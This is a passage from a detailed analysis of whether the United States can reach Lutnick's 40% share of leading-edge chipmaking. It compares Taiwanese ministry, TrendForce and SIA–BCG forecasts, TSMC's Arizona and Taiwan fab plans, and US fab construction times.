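Taiwanese companies have a more definite offer. The Commerce Department's *Restoring American Semiconductor Manufacturing Leadership*, its fact sheet on the agreement that the two sides signed in January 2026, gives the main terms:

- Taiwanese companies will make at least $250 billion of new direct investment in the United States, in advanced chips, energy and AI.
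- Taiwan will provide at least $250 billion in credit guarantees to support further investment by its companies, including suppliers to the chip industry.
- The United States will cap its general "reciprocal" tariff on Taiwanese goods at 15%, down from 20%.
- Taiwanese chipmakers that build in the United States can import a quota of chips free of Section 232 duties.

The $250 billion of guarantees make it easier for companies to borrow. Taiwan pays only if a borrower defaults, so the guarantees are not another $250 billion of spending. Only part of the direct investment is for fabs.

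The quota lets a company import up to 2.5 times its planned American capacity duty-free while it is building a fab, and 1.5 times once the fab is complete. A company building a fab for 20,000 wafers a month can import the equivalent of 50,000 a month during the approved construction period. Afterwards it can import 30,000 and make 20,000 in America, so its duty-free supply to the American market is still 50,000.

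A company that used its full quota and sold all its American output in the United States would then make 20,000 of every 50,000 wafers it sold there domestically, or 40%. One of Lutnick's 40% figures may come from this calculation, though the fact sheet doesn't give a target share. If so, it is again a share of American consumption, and a company could meet the terms without the United States coming near 40% of world production. But Lutnick has said that the deal called for Taiwan to move 40% of its chip production.

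The quota is valuable to a company only if the duty applies to the chips it wants to sell. Data centres are exempt, so TSMC doesn't yet need the quota for most AI accelerators. The 15% cap also has a legal problem. In February 2026 the Supreme Court struck down the sweeping tariffs Trump had imposed under emergency powers. The November proposals are partly meant to replace them, according to News India Times' *Trump proposes new tariffs on China, Europe, India and other trade partners* (2026). The chip quota is legally more secure because it falls under a different law, Section 232.

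Companies have not yet announced plans for all of the promised $250 billion. The Commerce Department's *Semiconductors* page credits the agreement with the $100 billion that TSMC added to its planned investment in July, bringing the company's total to $265 billion. Taiwan's economy minister said in September that other companies planned about $20 billion more. If only these two additions count as new, they make up a little under half of the $250 billion.

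### The case that policy can beat the forecasts

TSMC's plans are the best evidence for the administration. Lutnick, in remarks on the department's *Semiconductor Industry* page, said that a $6 billion grant under Biden had encouraged TSMC to spend $65 billion. By July 2026 the company had raised its planned spending to four times that amount without a larger grant. TSMC makes most of the world's leading-edge chips, so its decisions about where to build matter most. Washington has unusual leverage over those decisions because most of TSMC's revenue comes from American customers and Taiwan's government depends on American support.

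The published forecasts don't fully reflect this. SIA–BCG collected its data in March 2024, before the 35% credit, the agreement with Taiwan and $200 billion of TSMC's planned spending. TrendForce raised its American forecast for 2030 from 22% to 28% during 2025, so another upward revision wouldn't be surprising.

Chip companies began hiring in anticipation of subsidies as early as June 2021, more than a year before the CHIPS Act became law, according to a 2026 National Bureau of Economic Research working paper cited by the Congressional Research Service. The prospect of subsidies may therefore have influenced even some projects that preceded the Act. The government also had the power to fix some of the later delays. When TSMC postponed its second Arizona fab in January 2024, one of its reasons was uncertainty about its award. Congress has since exempted many subsidised projects from federal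 environmental review.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that opposes such subsidies, argues that most of the investment would probably have happened without them. Demand is certainly part of the explanation. TSMC has since moved volume production at its second Arizona fab up from 2028 to 2027, and an executive attributed the change to AI-related demand from customers. Demand explains why TSMC is building so much, but tariffs and subsidies are a likelier reason for putting so much of it in Arizona, where fabs cost more and take longer to build.

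Larger investment totals don't necessarily mean a larger share of advanced logic. Lutnick said in September that the country had secured $1.2 trillion for domestic chipmaking, compared with the $770 billion the Semiconductor Industry Association had counted a month earlier. The examples he gave a Senate subcommittee include $200 billion from Micron and $60 billion from Texas Instruments. Micron makes memory and Texas Instruments makes mostly older types of chip, so their fabs won't help the country reach a 40% share of leading-edge logic.

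### Why January 2029 is too soon

The date makes Lutnick's 40% target difficult to meet. At the end of November 2026, the administration had just under 26 months left. TSMC's chairman says a new fab takes two to three years to build, before production ramps up, and American projects have taken longer. TSMC announced its second Arizona fab in December 2022 and planned to start production in 2026. Even though TSMC recently accelerated the schedule, production will begin almost five years after the announcement. Micron started work on its New York fab in January 2026 and doesn't expect to open it until the third quarter of 2030.

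Extra money has a limited effect because companies can't always hire the people they need. In 2023 TSMC delayed its first Arizona fab because it couldn't find enough workers with experience installing equipment in a chip plant. Several companies are now competing for those workers.

The American share in January 2029 will therefore depend almost entirely on fabs already operating or under construction, and some of those will still be ramping up. TSMC's second fab, for example, will have been in volume production for about 13 to 18 months. TrendForce, which presumably counted those projects, expects a share of only 28% in 2030, a year after Lutnick's deadline and 12 percentage points below his goal.

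Before the deadline, policy can mostly affect how quickly companies install tools in buildings they have already started. TSMC has shown it can save about a year this way when customers are pressing for chips. Fabs started in 2026 or 2027 because of the tax credit or the Taiwan agreement could add much more capacity, but most of it would arrive in the early 2030s, when it could push the American share above SIA–BCG's forecast of 28% for 2032.

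## Taiwan's forecast and its expansion at home

Taiwan's government expects production to shift to America much more slowly. On 16 January 2026, the day after Taiwan and the United States concluded trade talks, Economy Minister Kung Ming-hsin told reporters that Taiwan would still make about 85% of chips at 5nm and newer nodes in 2030, and the United States 15%. He expected the split to be 80 to 20 by 2036. *Tax deal to lift competitiveness* (Kao, 2026) reported that Kung gave these figures when explaining why his ministry did not fear that $250 billion of investment in America would move the chip industry offshore.

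Kung has to reassure people in Taiwan. Many of them see the industry as a "silicon shield" that protects the island from a Chinese attack, and opposition legislators have complained that exporting advanced processes weakens that protection. He therefore has as much reason to quote a high share for Taiwan as American officials have to quote a high share for the United States.

### What the 85% covers

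Kung's two percentages can't be shares of the world total, because they add up to 100 and Samsung also makes chips at these nodes in South Korea.

The 85% and 80% are probably shares of TSMC's own capacity. When reporters asked Kung about Lutnick's 40% target, he said he didn't know how Lutnick had calculated it, but that Washington might be including investment by Intel, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron. According to 林 (Lin), in *台半導體40％移美？*, the two percentages were the ministry's own estimates, and Kung's answer implies that they left those other companies out. In February, when TSMC said it was considering 3nm production at its second fab in Kumamoto, Japan, Kung said the change would add only one or two percentage points to the overseas share, according to *台積電熊本二廠導入3奈米*, from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. The January split therefore didn't include a Japanese fab either.

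On this reading, Taiwan's share of world capacity is 85% multiplied by TSMC's share of world capacity at the same nodes. If TSMC owned 80% of that capacity, Taiwan would have 68% of the world total in 2030 and TSMC's American fabs would have 12%. Intel's and Samsung's American fabs would add to that 12%. Kung's 15% is therefore consistent with a much larger American share and is not directly comparable with TrendForce's 28%.

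Reports also differ on whether the split includes 5nm production. TrendForce's *TSMC’s Kumamoto 3nm Upgrade Highlights Overseas Output Reportedly Hitting 20% by 2028* (2026) describes it as covering "sub-5nm" production. But the Chinese phrase that Kung used normally includes 5nm, and Taiwanese reports in English say "5-nanometer or more" advanced. Including 5nm raises Taiwan's share, because TSMC built its large 5nm fabs there.

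Kung gave a vaguer forecast in October, after Trump said that the United States would soon control half of the world's chip capacity. Kung replied that Taiwan would hold about 70% to 80% of TSMC's worldwide capacity in 2035, 聯合新聞網 reported in *龔明鑫：台積電2035年全球產能 台灣仍占7至8成*. This time he named TSMC but no node, so the new range may include older chips. If it covers the same nodes as before, the ministry has lowered its forecast, since 80% is now the top of the range.

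SemiAnalysis, in *tsmc overseas fabs a success*, puts more than 90% of TSMC's total capacity in Taiwan. Analysts cited by TrendForce expect overseas fabs to provide about 20% or more of the company's output across all nodes by 2028. If both are right, Taiwan would reach the top of Kung's range for 2035 seven years early.

### Why Taipei calls 40% impossible

Vice Premier Cheng, who led the trade negotiations, rejected the American demand in February. According to Asia Financial, she said that Taiwan's dominance came from an ecosystem that had taken several decades to develop and could not be moved to America. A fab depends on suppliers of chemicals and parts, repair crews, packaging plants and experienced engineers, and in Taiwan most of them are close by. Cheng said Taiwan was willing to help the United States build a similar cluster, but would not relocate its science parks.

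She also argued that it is rational for companies to build in Taiwan first and invest abroad only after showing they can mass-produce a chip at home. She expected capacity in Taiwan to keep growing and far exceed Taiwanese investment in any other country. In January she had called the agreement an "extension and expansion" of the industry rather than a relocation, as quoted in Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan commits to investing US$250 billion in U.S. chip sector* (2026).

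The ecosystem argument explains why American production will be slow and expensive, but it doesn't rule out a large American share, because companies can build a second cluster without moving the original. Joe Stockunas, who heads SEMI's operations in the Americas, says more than 70 companies have already invested in Arizona. If TSMC kept 400,000 wafers a month of capacity at home and built another 270,000 in the United States, about 40% of the total would be American.

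Timing is a better argument. Kung said in February that he could not reach 40% by the end of Trump's term, however he calculated it. He pointed out that the fabs that could be running by then were already known, so anyone could check his calculation.

Lien Hsien-ming, president of the Chung-Hua Institution for Economic Research, a Taiwanese think tank, did the sum in public. 廖 (Liao), in *美拚川普任內先進製程4成？*, gives his wafer counts:

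| TSMC capacity | Node | Wafers a month |
|---|---|---|
| First Arizona fab | 4nm | 20,000 |
| Second Arizona fab, from 2027 | 3nm | 30,000 |
| Third Arizona fab, finished in 2028 at the earliest | 2nm | 30,000 |
| Company total, 2026 | 3nm | 200,000 |
| Company total, 2026 | 2nm | 140,000 |

Lien concluded that less than 15% of TSMC's advanced capacity would be in the United States when Trump leaves office, and doubted that the third fab would be in production by then.

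His estimate probably overstates Arizona's share, because it compares American capacity in 2028 with company totals for 2026. TSMC expects its 2nm capacity to grow by about 70% a year until 2028, which would raise it from Lien's figure of 140,000 wafers a month to about 405,000. If 3nm capacity elsewhere stayed at 200,000, the first two Arizona fabs would have about 8% of the total. Adding the third fab at its full capacity of 30,000 would raise the American share to about 12%. Both shares would be lower if the total included the 5nm fabs in Taiwan.

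The 140,000 figure may be too high, since the reports that Tom's Hardware collected put 2nm capacity closer to 90,000 with five fab buildings. If the calculation starts from 90,000 instead, the first two Arizona fabs would have about 10%.

Lutnick would presumably count Intel and Samsung too. Even so, if TSMC had capacity for 655,000 wafers a month at the end of 2028, with 50,000 of them in Arizona, other companies would need capacity for more than 350,000 a month in the United States to bring the country's share to 40%. That is nearly as much as TSMC's projected 2nm capacity worldwide, and including Samsung's fabs in South Korea would raise the requirement further. It is therefore fair to call a 40% share by January 2029 "impossible".

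### What TSMC is building in Taiwan

In October 2025, Kung told the Taipei Times and other reporters that TSMC was building ten fabs in Taiwan and planning six in the United States. In October 2026, Wei told investors that the company was building 13 fabs in Taiwan over the next several years and five or six abroad, according to NOWnews' *台積電法說／魏哲家放話拿下全部生意*.

On that count, Taiwan has about 70% of the projects. The count is only a rough guide to capacity, because the 13 include packaging plants and fabs differ in size. The ratio is less favourable to Taiwan than 85 to 15. If new fabs at home and abroad were the same size, Taiwan's share of TSMC's capacity would fall towards 70%, but slowly, because most of the existing fabs are in Taiwan.

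The dates for Taiwan's new advanced capacity are as follows.

| Site | Node | Volume production |
|---|---|---|
| Hsinchu and Kaohsiung | 2nm | began in the fourth quarter of 2025 |
| Tainan, new fab | 3nm | first half of 2027 |
| Tainan, additional fab | 3nm | first half of 2028 |

TSMC is opening the 2nm fabs in stages. In May 2026, TSMC vice president B.Z. Tien said the company was ramping up 2nm production at five fabs during the year, as Wang reported in *TSMC expects global chip revenue to hit US$1.5tn*. The fabs are in Hsinchu, TSMC's home city and research base in the north, and Kaohsiung, in the south.

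At the same event, TSMC forecast that its 2nm capacity would grow 70% a year from 2026 to 2028, or 2.9-fold over the two years. Wei's October statement that 2nm capacity would more than double in 2027 suggests that growth will be faster that year than in 2028. If capacity exactly doubled in 2027, growth of 45% in 2028 would meet the forecast.

Sales figures support the claim that 2nm production is growing fast. The 2nm process brought in 8% of TSMC's sales in the third quarter of 2026, up from 3% in the second, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). TSMC's forecast for the fourth quarter implies third-quarter revenue of about $47 billion, so 2nm chips brought in roughly $3.7 billion. At the reported price of $30,000 a wafer, that is a little over 40,000 wafers a month, three times the estimate for the previous quarter. TSMC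 made all of them in Taiwan, the only place it produces 2nm chips so far.

TSMC is dividing its new 3nm fabs more evenly between Taiwan and other countries. In July, it planned three, one each in Taiwan, Arizona and Japan. It has since added the second Tainan fab, so two of the four are abroad. Wei said TSMC doesn't normally add much capacity at a node once it has reached its target, but demand had exceeded its expectations. Because 3nm is no longer the newest process, the company can expand it overseas without sending its latest technology there.

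TSMC also earns higher margins in Taiwan. It expects its new overseas fabs to reduce its gross margin by two to three percentage points in the early stages of their ramp and by three to four points later. TSMC can afford this, since its gross margin was 67.7% in the second quarter, but the difference gives it a commercial reason to keep most of its production in Taiwan, whatever the government wants.

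### TSMC's 30% against the ministry's 15%

The most serious challenge to Kung's forecast comes from TSMC. At a Goldman Sachs conference in September 2026, the company said that on current plans about 30% of its capacity at 2nm and newer nodes would be outside Taiwan over the next five years, mostly in Arizona. 聯合新聞網 reported the figure in one sentence at the end of *台積：長期毛利率56%有信心*, an article about profit margins.

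The two forecasts cover different nodes. Kung's 15% is a share of everything from 5nm down, including the large 5nm and 3nm fabs already running in Taiwan. TSMC's 30% covers only 2nm and newer nodes. If those nodes made up half of TSMC's capacity from 5nm down by 2031, the 30% alone would put 15% of the total abroad. If a tenth of the older half were also abroad, the overseas share would be 20%, a level Kung did not expect until 2036.

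TSMC may take longer than five years to reach the 30% overseas share. At the projected 2028 level of about 405,000 wafers a month, 30% would be more than 120,000, or four fabs of the size Lien gives for Arizona's third. TSMC will have more 2nm capacity in 2031 than in 2028, so it would need even more overseas fabs by then. In mid-2026 it had one 2nm fab under construction in Arizona and expected to start work on another that year. It could build and ramp up four or more by 2031, but with little room for delay.

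Kung's 85% for 2030 therefore looks reasonable as a share of TSMC's capacity, and his 80% for 2036 looks a little high. He made both forecasts before TSMC added $100 billion to its Arizona plans in July. Wei has also said that TSMC is evaluating production in Texas, possibly with Terafab, Elon Musk's planned chip plant. He said this was under discussion and insisted that TSMC would have to run any fab itself, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC evaluating Texas production, cooperation with Terafab* (2026).

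SEMI's Stockunas expects a larger shift in the long run. He said in an interview that the United States could reach 40% of the world's most advanced capacity by the end of the 2030s if the Texas projects go ahead, and named staffing as the main difficulty (聯合新聞網, *SEMI美洲總裁：美最先進半導體占比至2030年代末上看4成*). If TSMC had 80% of that capacity and placed 30% of its share in America, that would account for 24 percentage points, and Intel, Samsung and Terafab would have to supply the other 16. Stockunas speaks for companies that sell equipment to new fabs.

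### The rule on technology abroad

Taiwanese officials and journalists often refer to a rule that TSMC's overseas fabs must stay one or even two generations behind its fabs in Taiwan. It is usually called "N-1", where N is the newest node in production in Taiwan. If N is 2nm, an N-1 rule would allow a company to make 3nm chips abroad.

Kung said in February that the government had written the N-1 standard to restrict investment in China, and that it did not require a technology gap in the United States, Japan or elsewhere. Large overseas investments still need government approval under Taiwan's Statute for Industrial Innovation. 聯合新聞網, in *繼赴美國之後 台積電將在熊本投資3奈米…經長龔明鑫這樣說*, quotes Kung as saying that the ministry would judge them on national security and the development of industry as a whole. At the time, the ministry had received no application for either the Kumamoto change or the $100 billion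 that TSMC had added to its Arizona plans in 2025.

Taipei could therefore still block or delay a project, but refusing one in Arizona would endanger the trade agreement it has just negotiated. The review is more useful for influencing the terms of an investment than for limiting the American share.

Kung argues that the law need not require a technology gap between Taiwan and overseas plants because one arises in practice. TSMC develops each process in Taiwan and brings it to volume production there before transferring it. His example is Kumamoto, which will start making 3nm chips after Taiwan has moved to 2nm. In *經長︰3大優先留台 半導體不會空洞化*, 廖 and 鍾 (Liao and Chung) report his promise that the most advanced technology, the largest capacity and the highest value added would stay in Taiwan.

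TSMC has a good engineering reason to start new processes in Taiwan before copying them elsewhere. A new process has many defects at first, and the people who developed it have to work with the fab's engineers to find the causes and change the recipes. This is easier when the two groups are a short drive or train ride apart. According to SemiAnalysis, 87% of TSMC's employees are in Taiwan, so starting a node elsewhere would mean sending many of its best engineers abroad just when the next process needed them. Once a process is stable, TSMC can copy the tools and settings at another site.

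The practice has held so far. TSMC expects to start 3nm production in Arizona in the third quarter of 2027, nearly two years after it began 2nm production in Taiwan. But the delay between Taiwan and Arizona is shrinking. If the third Arizona fab opens in 2028 or 2029, it will make 2nm chips about three years after Taiwan did, compared with almost five years for 3nm. TSMC plans to be making A14 chips by then, so Arizona would still be a node behind.

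A one-node gap does little to protect Taiwan's share of a broad category such as 5nm and below, because TSMC could start every process in Taiwan and still build most of its 2nm fabs in America a few years later. The gap matters more for the newest chips. Taiwan could make nearly all of TSMC's output at each new node for the first years, even while its share of the broader category was falling.

### Power, water, land and engineers

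Electricity supply may limit expansion in Taiwan before demand for chips does. TSMC alone uses about a tenth of the island's power. Newer nodes tend to need more power per wafer because they require more passes through extreme-ultraviolet machines, which use a lot of electricity. A fab also has to run day and night, because an interruption can ruin wafers that have spent weeks in production.

Taiwan imports nearly all its fuel, and it closed its last working nuclear reactor in May 2025. The remaining options are slow. Kung said in October that gas from Alaska, which Taiwan's state oil company is considering buying, could not reach the island before 2032, too late for any of the fabs due by 2030. More imported gas would also increase Taiwan's dependence on shipping, and so its vulnerability to a blockade.

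Water is a less constant problem, but it can become urgent. During the 2021 drought, TSMC trucked in water to keep its fabs supplied. Much of the new capacity is in Tainan and Kaohsiung, where most of the rain falls in summer. Recycling reduces the amount of water a fab takes from reservoirs, but treating it uses more electricity.

A shortage of land is unlikely to delay the 13 fabs TSMC is already building. It will matter more for later fabs, which will need large, stable sites with power lines, water and suppliers nearby. The company can postpone the problem by re-equipping old fabs, as it is doing by converting 5nm lines to 3nm.

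The supply of engineers may be harder to expand than any of these. TSMC has more than 83,000 employees, about 72,000 of them in Taiwan based on SemiAnalysis's figure of 87%, and its overseas fabs draw experienced staff from the same pool. In Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan should diversify as chip sector expands overseas* (2026), an American scholar urged the island to keep resources for other industries and expand chip production with trusted partners abroad. Taiwan would be choosing a lower share of leading-edge capacity if it followed that advice.

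When TSMC told analysts in July that it foresaw no bottlenecks to its expansion, it was referring to equipment deliveries. Shortages in Taiwan would reduce the world's supply of advanced chips more than they would change each country's share. If TSMC's 2nm capacity grew by 50% a year instead of 70%, it would reach about 315,000 wafers a month in 2028 rather than 405,000, but the share of the first two Arizona fabs would rise only from about 8% to 9%.

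## The forecasts put on one basis

Kung expects the United States to have 15% of advanced capacity in 2030, while TrendForce's latest forecast is 28%. Much of the difference comes from what each counts. Kung's figures only split capacity between Taiwan and the United States, so the table converts the other forecasts to the same form. The table also includes Lutnick's 50% target, which measures something else.

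| Source | Nodes | What it measures | Date | Taiwan to US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIA–BCG, May 2024 | newer than 10nm | capacity of all logic fabs, worldwide | 2032 | 63 to 37 |
| TrendForce, March 2025 | 16/14nm and newer | capacity of foundries, worldwide | 2030 | 73 to 27 |
| TrendForce, December 2025 | 16/14nm and newer | capacity of foundries, worldwide | 2030 | 66 to 34 |
| Taiwan's economy ministry, January 2026 | 5nm and newer | capacity in Taiwan and the US, probably TSMC's alone | 2030 | 85 to 15 |
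| The same | 5nm and newer | the same | 2036 | 80 to 20 |
| Lutnick, September 2025 | not stated | consumption: half of the chips Americans use | none | no equivalent |

The conversion divides Taiwan's share and the United States' share by the sum of the two. SIA–BCG gives Taiwan 47% and the United States 28%, which add up to 75%, so Taiwan's converted share is 63%. The converted figure leaves out the quarter of world capacity that SIA–BCG places in other countries, so the original 47% is the better guide to how much capacity the world would lose if Taiwan's fabs stopped.

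The TrendForce release of March 2025 does not define the node threshold, so the threshold for the two TrendForce rows is inferred from earlier releases, such as *China and US Bolster Semiconductor Independence*. This inference is fairly safe, because an American share of 11% in 2021 makes sense only if the count includes the 14nm-class lines that GlobalFoundries runs in New York and Samsung runs in Austin.

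Consumption figures can't go in the last column because they depend on who buys the chips. According to Yole Group's *Semiconductor Foundry Landscape to Transform by 2030*, American companies account for 57% of the demand for foundry wafers but own only 10% of foundry capacity. The share located in the United States is smaller, at 6% in TrendForce's count for 2023, partly because GlobalFoundries also has fabs in Germany and Singapore. By Yole's figures, half of American demand would be about 28% of the world's foundry wafers, well below the 38% that TSMC's customer mix implies, because Yole includes older nodes and other foundries.

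### How much the definitions explain

TrendForce's estimates of Taiwan's existing share vary enough that even the forecasts' starting points are uncertain. *Localization of Chip Manufacturing Rising* relayed a TrendForce figure of 61% for 2022, but TrendForce later gave 71% for 2021 and 68% for 2023. For 2024, TrendForce gave 66% in May, but in November the Taipei Times reported 71%. Taiwan can't have lost ten percentage points of the world's capacity in one year and regained seven in the next, so TrendForce must have changed its data or its rules. A difference of three or four points between two forecasts is therefore too small to mean much.

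The threshold has a larger effect. TrendForce's shares for 2023 convert to a split of 85 to 15. Kung forecasts the same split for 2030, but for much newer nodes. Since SIA–BCG found no American capacity newer than 10nm in 2022, changing the threshold from 16nm to 7nm would have brought the 2023 split close to 100 to 0.

This effect should be smaller by 2030, because companies are adding most of their new capacity at newer nodes. If the production lines running in the United States in 2023 stay the same size and the world total doubles, their share of advanced capacity will fall from 12% to 6%. About six of the 22 percentage points that TrendForce forecast for the United States in March 2025 could then come from those older lines.

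The forecasts are also for different years. If the SIA–BCG shares changed in a straight line between 2022 and 2032, Taiwan would have about 51% of capacity in 2030 and the United States 22%, a 70 to 30 split between the two. That is between TrendForce's two forecasts for 2030. It probably overstates the US share, because the United States had almost no capacity newer than 10nm until the end of 2024 and many of its fabs are due late in the period.

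Kung's forecast is still well apart from the others, and the likeliest reason is that it leaves out every company except TSMC. Let t be TSMC's share of world capacity at 5nm and newer, and u the fraction of other companies' capacity that is in the United States. If those companies have no such capacity in Taiwan, then:

Taiwan's share = 0.85 × t

US share = 0.15 × t + u × (1 − t)

No one has published t or u for 2030, but plausible values give these splits between Taiwan and the United States:

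| | A quarter of other companies' capacity in the US | Half of it in the US |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC has 80% of the world total | 80 to 20 | 76 to 24 |
| TSMC has 70% of the world total | 77 to 23 | 70 to 30 |

Including the other companies therefore raises the American side from 15 to between 20 and 30, without changing Kung's view of TSMC. TrendForce's March 2025 split of 73 to 27 is within that range, but its December split of 66 to 34 is above it. If TSMC had 70% of the world total, the December split would require two-thirds of all other companies' capacity to be in America, which is hard to believe when Samsung has most of its fabs in South Korea and SMIC has its fabs in China. Old 14nm lines could make up the difference, but TrendForce's foundry count should also leave out some of Intel's capacity, which would lower the American figure.

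The published figures therefore don't prove that TrendForce and Taiwan's ministry disagree about when any particular fab will open. They may well disagree, but neither has published a list of fabs that would settle it.

TrendForce revised its own forecast by six points in nine months during 2025, a large change for a date only five years away. Its definitions presumably stayed the same, so the revision is better evidence of uncertainty about the future.

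Newer information about TSMC also cannot explain why SIA–BCG has the highest figure for the United States, because its forecast is the oldest of the four. The high figure must come from other companies' projects, the later date being forecast, or the cost per wafer that BCG assumed.

### Why a fixed threshold flatters late entrants

SIA–BCG uses the same 10nm threshold for 2022 and 2032. This makes the two years comparable, but the category includes more ageing nodes over time, which favours a country that starts late.

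TSMC's first Arizona fab, for example, makes 4nm chips. All of its capacity will count as advanced in 2032, but none of it will be leading-edge by the definition Varadarajan and colleagues expect for 2030. *超預期！台積電2026中國技術論壇登場* (陳, 2026) reported that in June 2026 TSMC planned to have A16, which adds power delivery through the back of the chip, ready for production by the end of the year. TSMC also planned further versions of 2nm for 2027 and 2028.

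By Lien's wafer counts, as 廖 gave them, Arizona would have about 12% of TSMC's combined 4nm, 3nm and 2nm capacity in 2028, with all three Arizona fabs at full capacity. Counting only 2nm lowers the share to 7% for the same fabs.

In the SEMI forecast reported by SemiMedia (2025), nodes at 2nm and below make up only a little over a third of world capacity at 7nm and below in 2028. A country could therefore have 28% of that capacity without making any 2nm wafers.

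A fixed threshold is still reasonable for some purposes. In 2032, a 4nm fab would be very valuable for continuing to make useful processors during a blockade, but less valuable for making the fastest chips of that year.

### Why the United States started at zero

The 10nm threshold also affects the starting figure, because of Intel. In 2022 Intel was making large numbers of processors in Oregon and Arizona on a process it had introduced as 10nm. In 2021 it had renamed an improved version "Intel 7", on the grounds that its transistors were about as dense as those of other companies' 7nm processes.

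The SIA–BCG definition covers only processes newer than 10nm, so this capacity would qualify under its new name but not its old one. Varadarajan and colleagues appear to have used the old name, since they put 10nm itself in the next band and seem to give the United States about 28% of logic capacity between 10nm and 22nm in 2022.

Counting Intel's renamed process could have changed the national shares noticeably. Projecting SEMI's 2024 world total for 7nm and below back to 2022 at 14% growth a year gives roughly 650,000 wafers a month. If Intel had capacity for 70,000 wafers a month on that process in the United States (an invented figure), counting it would have raised the American share from 0% to about 10% and lowered Taiwan's from 69% to 62%.

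If Intel converts some of those lines to newer processes, they will count as advanced for the first time, and the American share will rise without a new building. Part of the forecast rise from zero to 28% would then come from upgrading capacity that was already competitive with other companies' 7nm.

### How many fabs each share would take

A share target is harder to reach than it looks, because every fab a country builds also raises the world total. If a country has capacity C and everyone else has E, its share is s = C/(C + E). Solving for C gives:

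C = E × s/(1 − s)

A country needs about 0.18 times the rest of the world's capacity to have a 15% share, 0.39 times to have 28%, and 0.67 times to have 40%, the share of leading-edge manufacturing that Lutnick wants. To have 50%, it needs as much capacity as the rest of the world combined.

Turning these multiples into fabs takes three assumptions:

- The class is 7nm and below. SEMI expects 1.4 million wafers a month worldwide in 2028, and allowing 100,000 of those for the United States leaves 1.3 million elsewhere.
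- Capacity elsewhere either stays at 1.3 million until 2032 or grows by 10% a year, the rate SEMI's forecast implies for 2027 and 2028, to 1.9 million.
- Each fab can start 30,000 wafers a month, the size Lien gives for TSMC's second and third in Arizona.

| US share | Multiple of everyone else's capacity | Fabs if the rest stays at 1.3 million | Fabs if the rest grows to 1.9 million |
|---|---|---|---|
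| 15% | 0.18 | 8 | 11 |
| 22% | 0.28 | 12 | 18 |
| 28% | 0.39 | 17 | 25 |
| 40% | 0.67 | 29 | 42 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 43 | 63 |

These totals include any American fabs already running. They also depend on fab size. If each fab had a capacity of 20,000 wafers a month, a 28% share would require 25 fabs instead of 17.

Some new American fabs will presumably replace ones that companies would otherwise have built elsewhere. If all of them did, the world total would stay at 1.4 million and a 28% share would take about 13 fabs instead of 17. This assumption is probably closer to the truth for TSMC, which has to divide a limited number of engineers and machines among its sites.

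Even 13 is a lot. In March 2025, TrendForce described a plan for six TSMC fabs in Arizona. If the first can start 20,000 wafers a month and the other five 30,000 each, they come to 170,000, or about 12% of the world total if the rest of the world starts 1.3 million. The remainder would have to come from Intel, Samsung and whatever TSMC builds with its latest $100 billion. According to 陳, TSMC opened an average of four new fabs a year worldwide between 2017 and 2024. At that pace, 17 fabs would take more than four years, with all of them built in one country. The company has since sped up, and The Standard's *TSMC says global chip market to hit US$1.5 trillion by 2030* reports that it plans nine new phases for 2026, though these include packaging plants.

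Kung's 15% is much easier to reach because it is a share of TSMC's capacity alone. If TSMC had capacity for 800,000 wafers a month outside the United States (about 600,000 at 3nm and 2nm, and an assumed 200,000 at 5nm), it would need about 140,000 in Arizona to reach 15%. That would take five fabs rather than eight, which is within TSMC's existing plan if it builds them on time.

Kung also said in July 2026 that TSMC had announced 16 fabs and packaging plants in Taiwan and that the United States would never build that many, according to EdexLive's *Semiconductor career paths hinge on Taiwan-US production balance*. He may be right about TSMC, but a 28% US share would require about that many American fabs across all companies.

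Each additional point of share requires more new capacity than the one before. With the rest of the world at 1.3 million wafers a month, the United States would need about 12 more fabs to go from 28% to 40%, twice as many as to go from zero to 12%. If capacity elsewhere grew by 10% a year, the United States would have to add about 50,000 wafers a month of capacity each year, or nearly two fabs, to keep a 28% share.

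## TSMC's Arizona fabs against their schedule

TSMC's Arizona campus is the largest part of the American build-up, so the American share in 2030 and 2032 depends heavily on how fast the company can build and equip fabs there. Fabs generally take longer to build in the United States than in Taiwan, with estimates ranging from a few extra months to twice as long.

### How long fabs take to build

The most careful measurement of fab construction times is VerWey's *No Permits, No Fabs* (2021). VerWey used SEMI's database to find about 635 fabs built on new sites between 1990 and 2020, and counted the days from the start of construction to the start of production. The average was 682 days worldwide, 654 in Taiwan and 736 in the Americas.

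Between 2010 and 2020, the last of the three decades, a new American fab took 918 days on average and a Taiwanese one 642, a difference of nine months. Since the 1990s, construction had slowed by 38% in the United States but by only 5% in Taiwan. TrendForce quotes the 736 days as the figure for the United States alone, which makes the gap with Taiwan look like less than three months.

The American average for that decade is based on only 22 fabs. VerWey left out extensions of existing sites, which is how TSMC does much of its building in Taiwan and is now expanding in Arizona. The decade averages also don't adjust for fab size, and large fabs can take longer in any country. Taiwan's few fabs with capacity for 100,000 or more wafers a month averaged 731 days.

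Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much* reports a larger gap, using figures from Exyte, a German company that designs and builds fabs. They suggest that an American fab takes twice as long to build as a Taiwanese one and costs twice as much. This is one contractor's comparison, not an average over a known sample, but TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, describes a similar delay. In TechPowerUp's *News Posts matching #Arizona*, he says that every step in Arizona needs a permit and that the work then takes "at least twice as long as in Taiwan".

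VerWey blames permits for part of the delay. He cites a White House count of 1,276 federal environmental impact statements, which took an average of 4.5 years each, and a finding that air-quality permits can take 12 to 18 months for some large projects. But the impact statements covered every kind of construction. VerWey also measures time from the start of construction, so permits that a company needs before it can break ground can't explain the nine months.

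Permits for later steps could explain some of the delay, and most of those are probably local. The federal Environmental Protection Agency issues less than 5% of environmental permits, according to *What Environmental Regulations Mean for Fab Construction*, a guide from the think tank CSIS. Congress has exempted many subsidised fabs from federal environmental review, which removes the risk of a very long delay but leaves most of the paperwork. Where Arizona had no suitable rules for a fab, TSMC had to help create them. Wei says the company hired experts and established 18,000 rules, at a cost of $35 million.

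The money is trivial for a project of this size, but the time may not be.

Problems with labour and supplies have also slowed the work. TSMC couldn't find enough experienced people to install equipment in its first Arizona fab, and American builders have had less practice building fabs than Taiwanese ones. The number of new American fabs fell from 55 in the 1990s to 22 in the 2010s, while Taiwan, though much smaller, built 27 in each of those decades. Suppliers also find it hard to build in the United States. One Taiwanese producer of specialty gases told VerWey's sources that a factory would cost five to six times as much to build there as in Taiwan.

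A shortage of experience should ease as the same crews move from one building to the next, but problems with permits, wages and the distance from suppliers will ease more slowly, if at all.

### The dates for each fab

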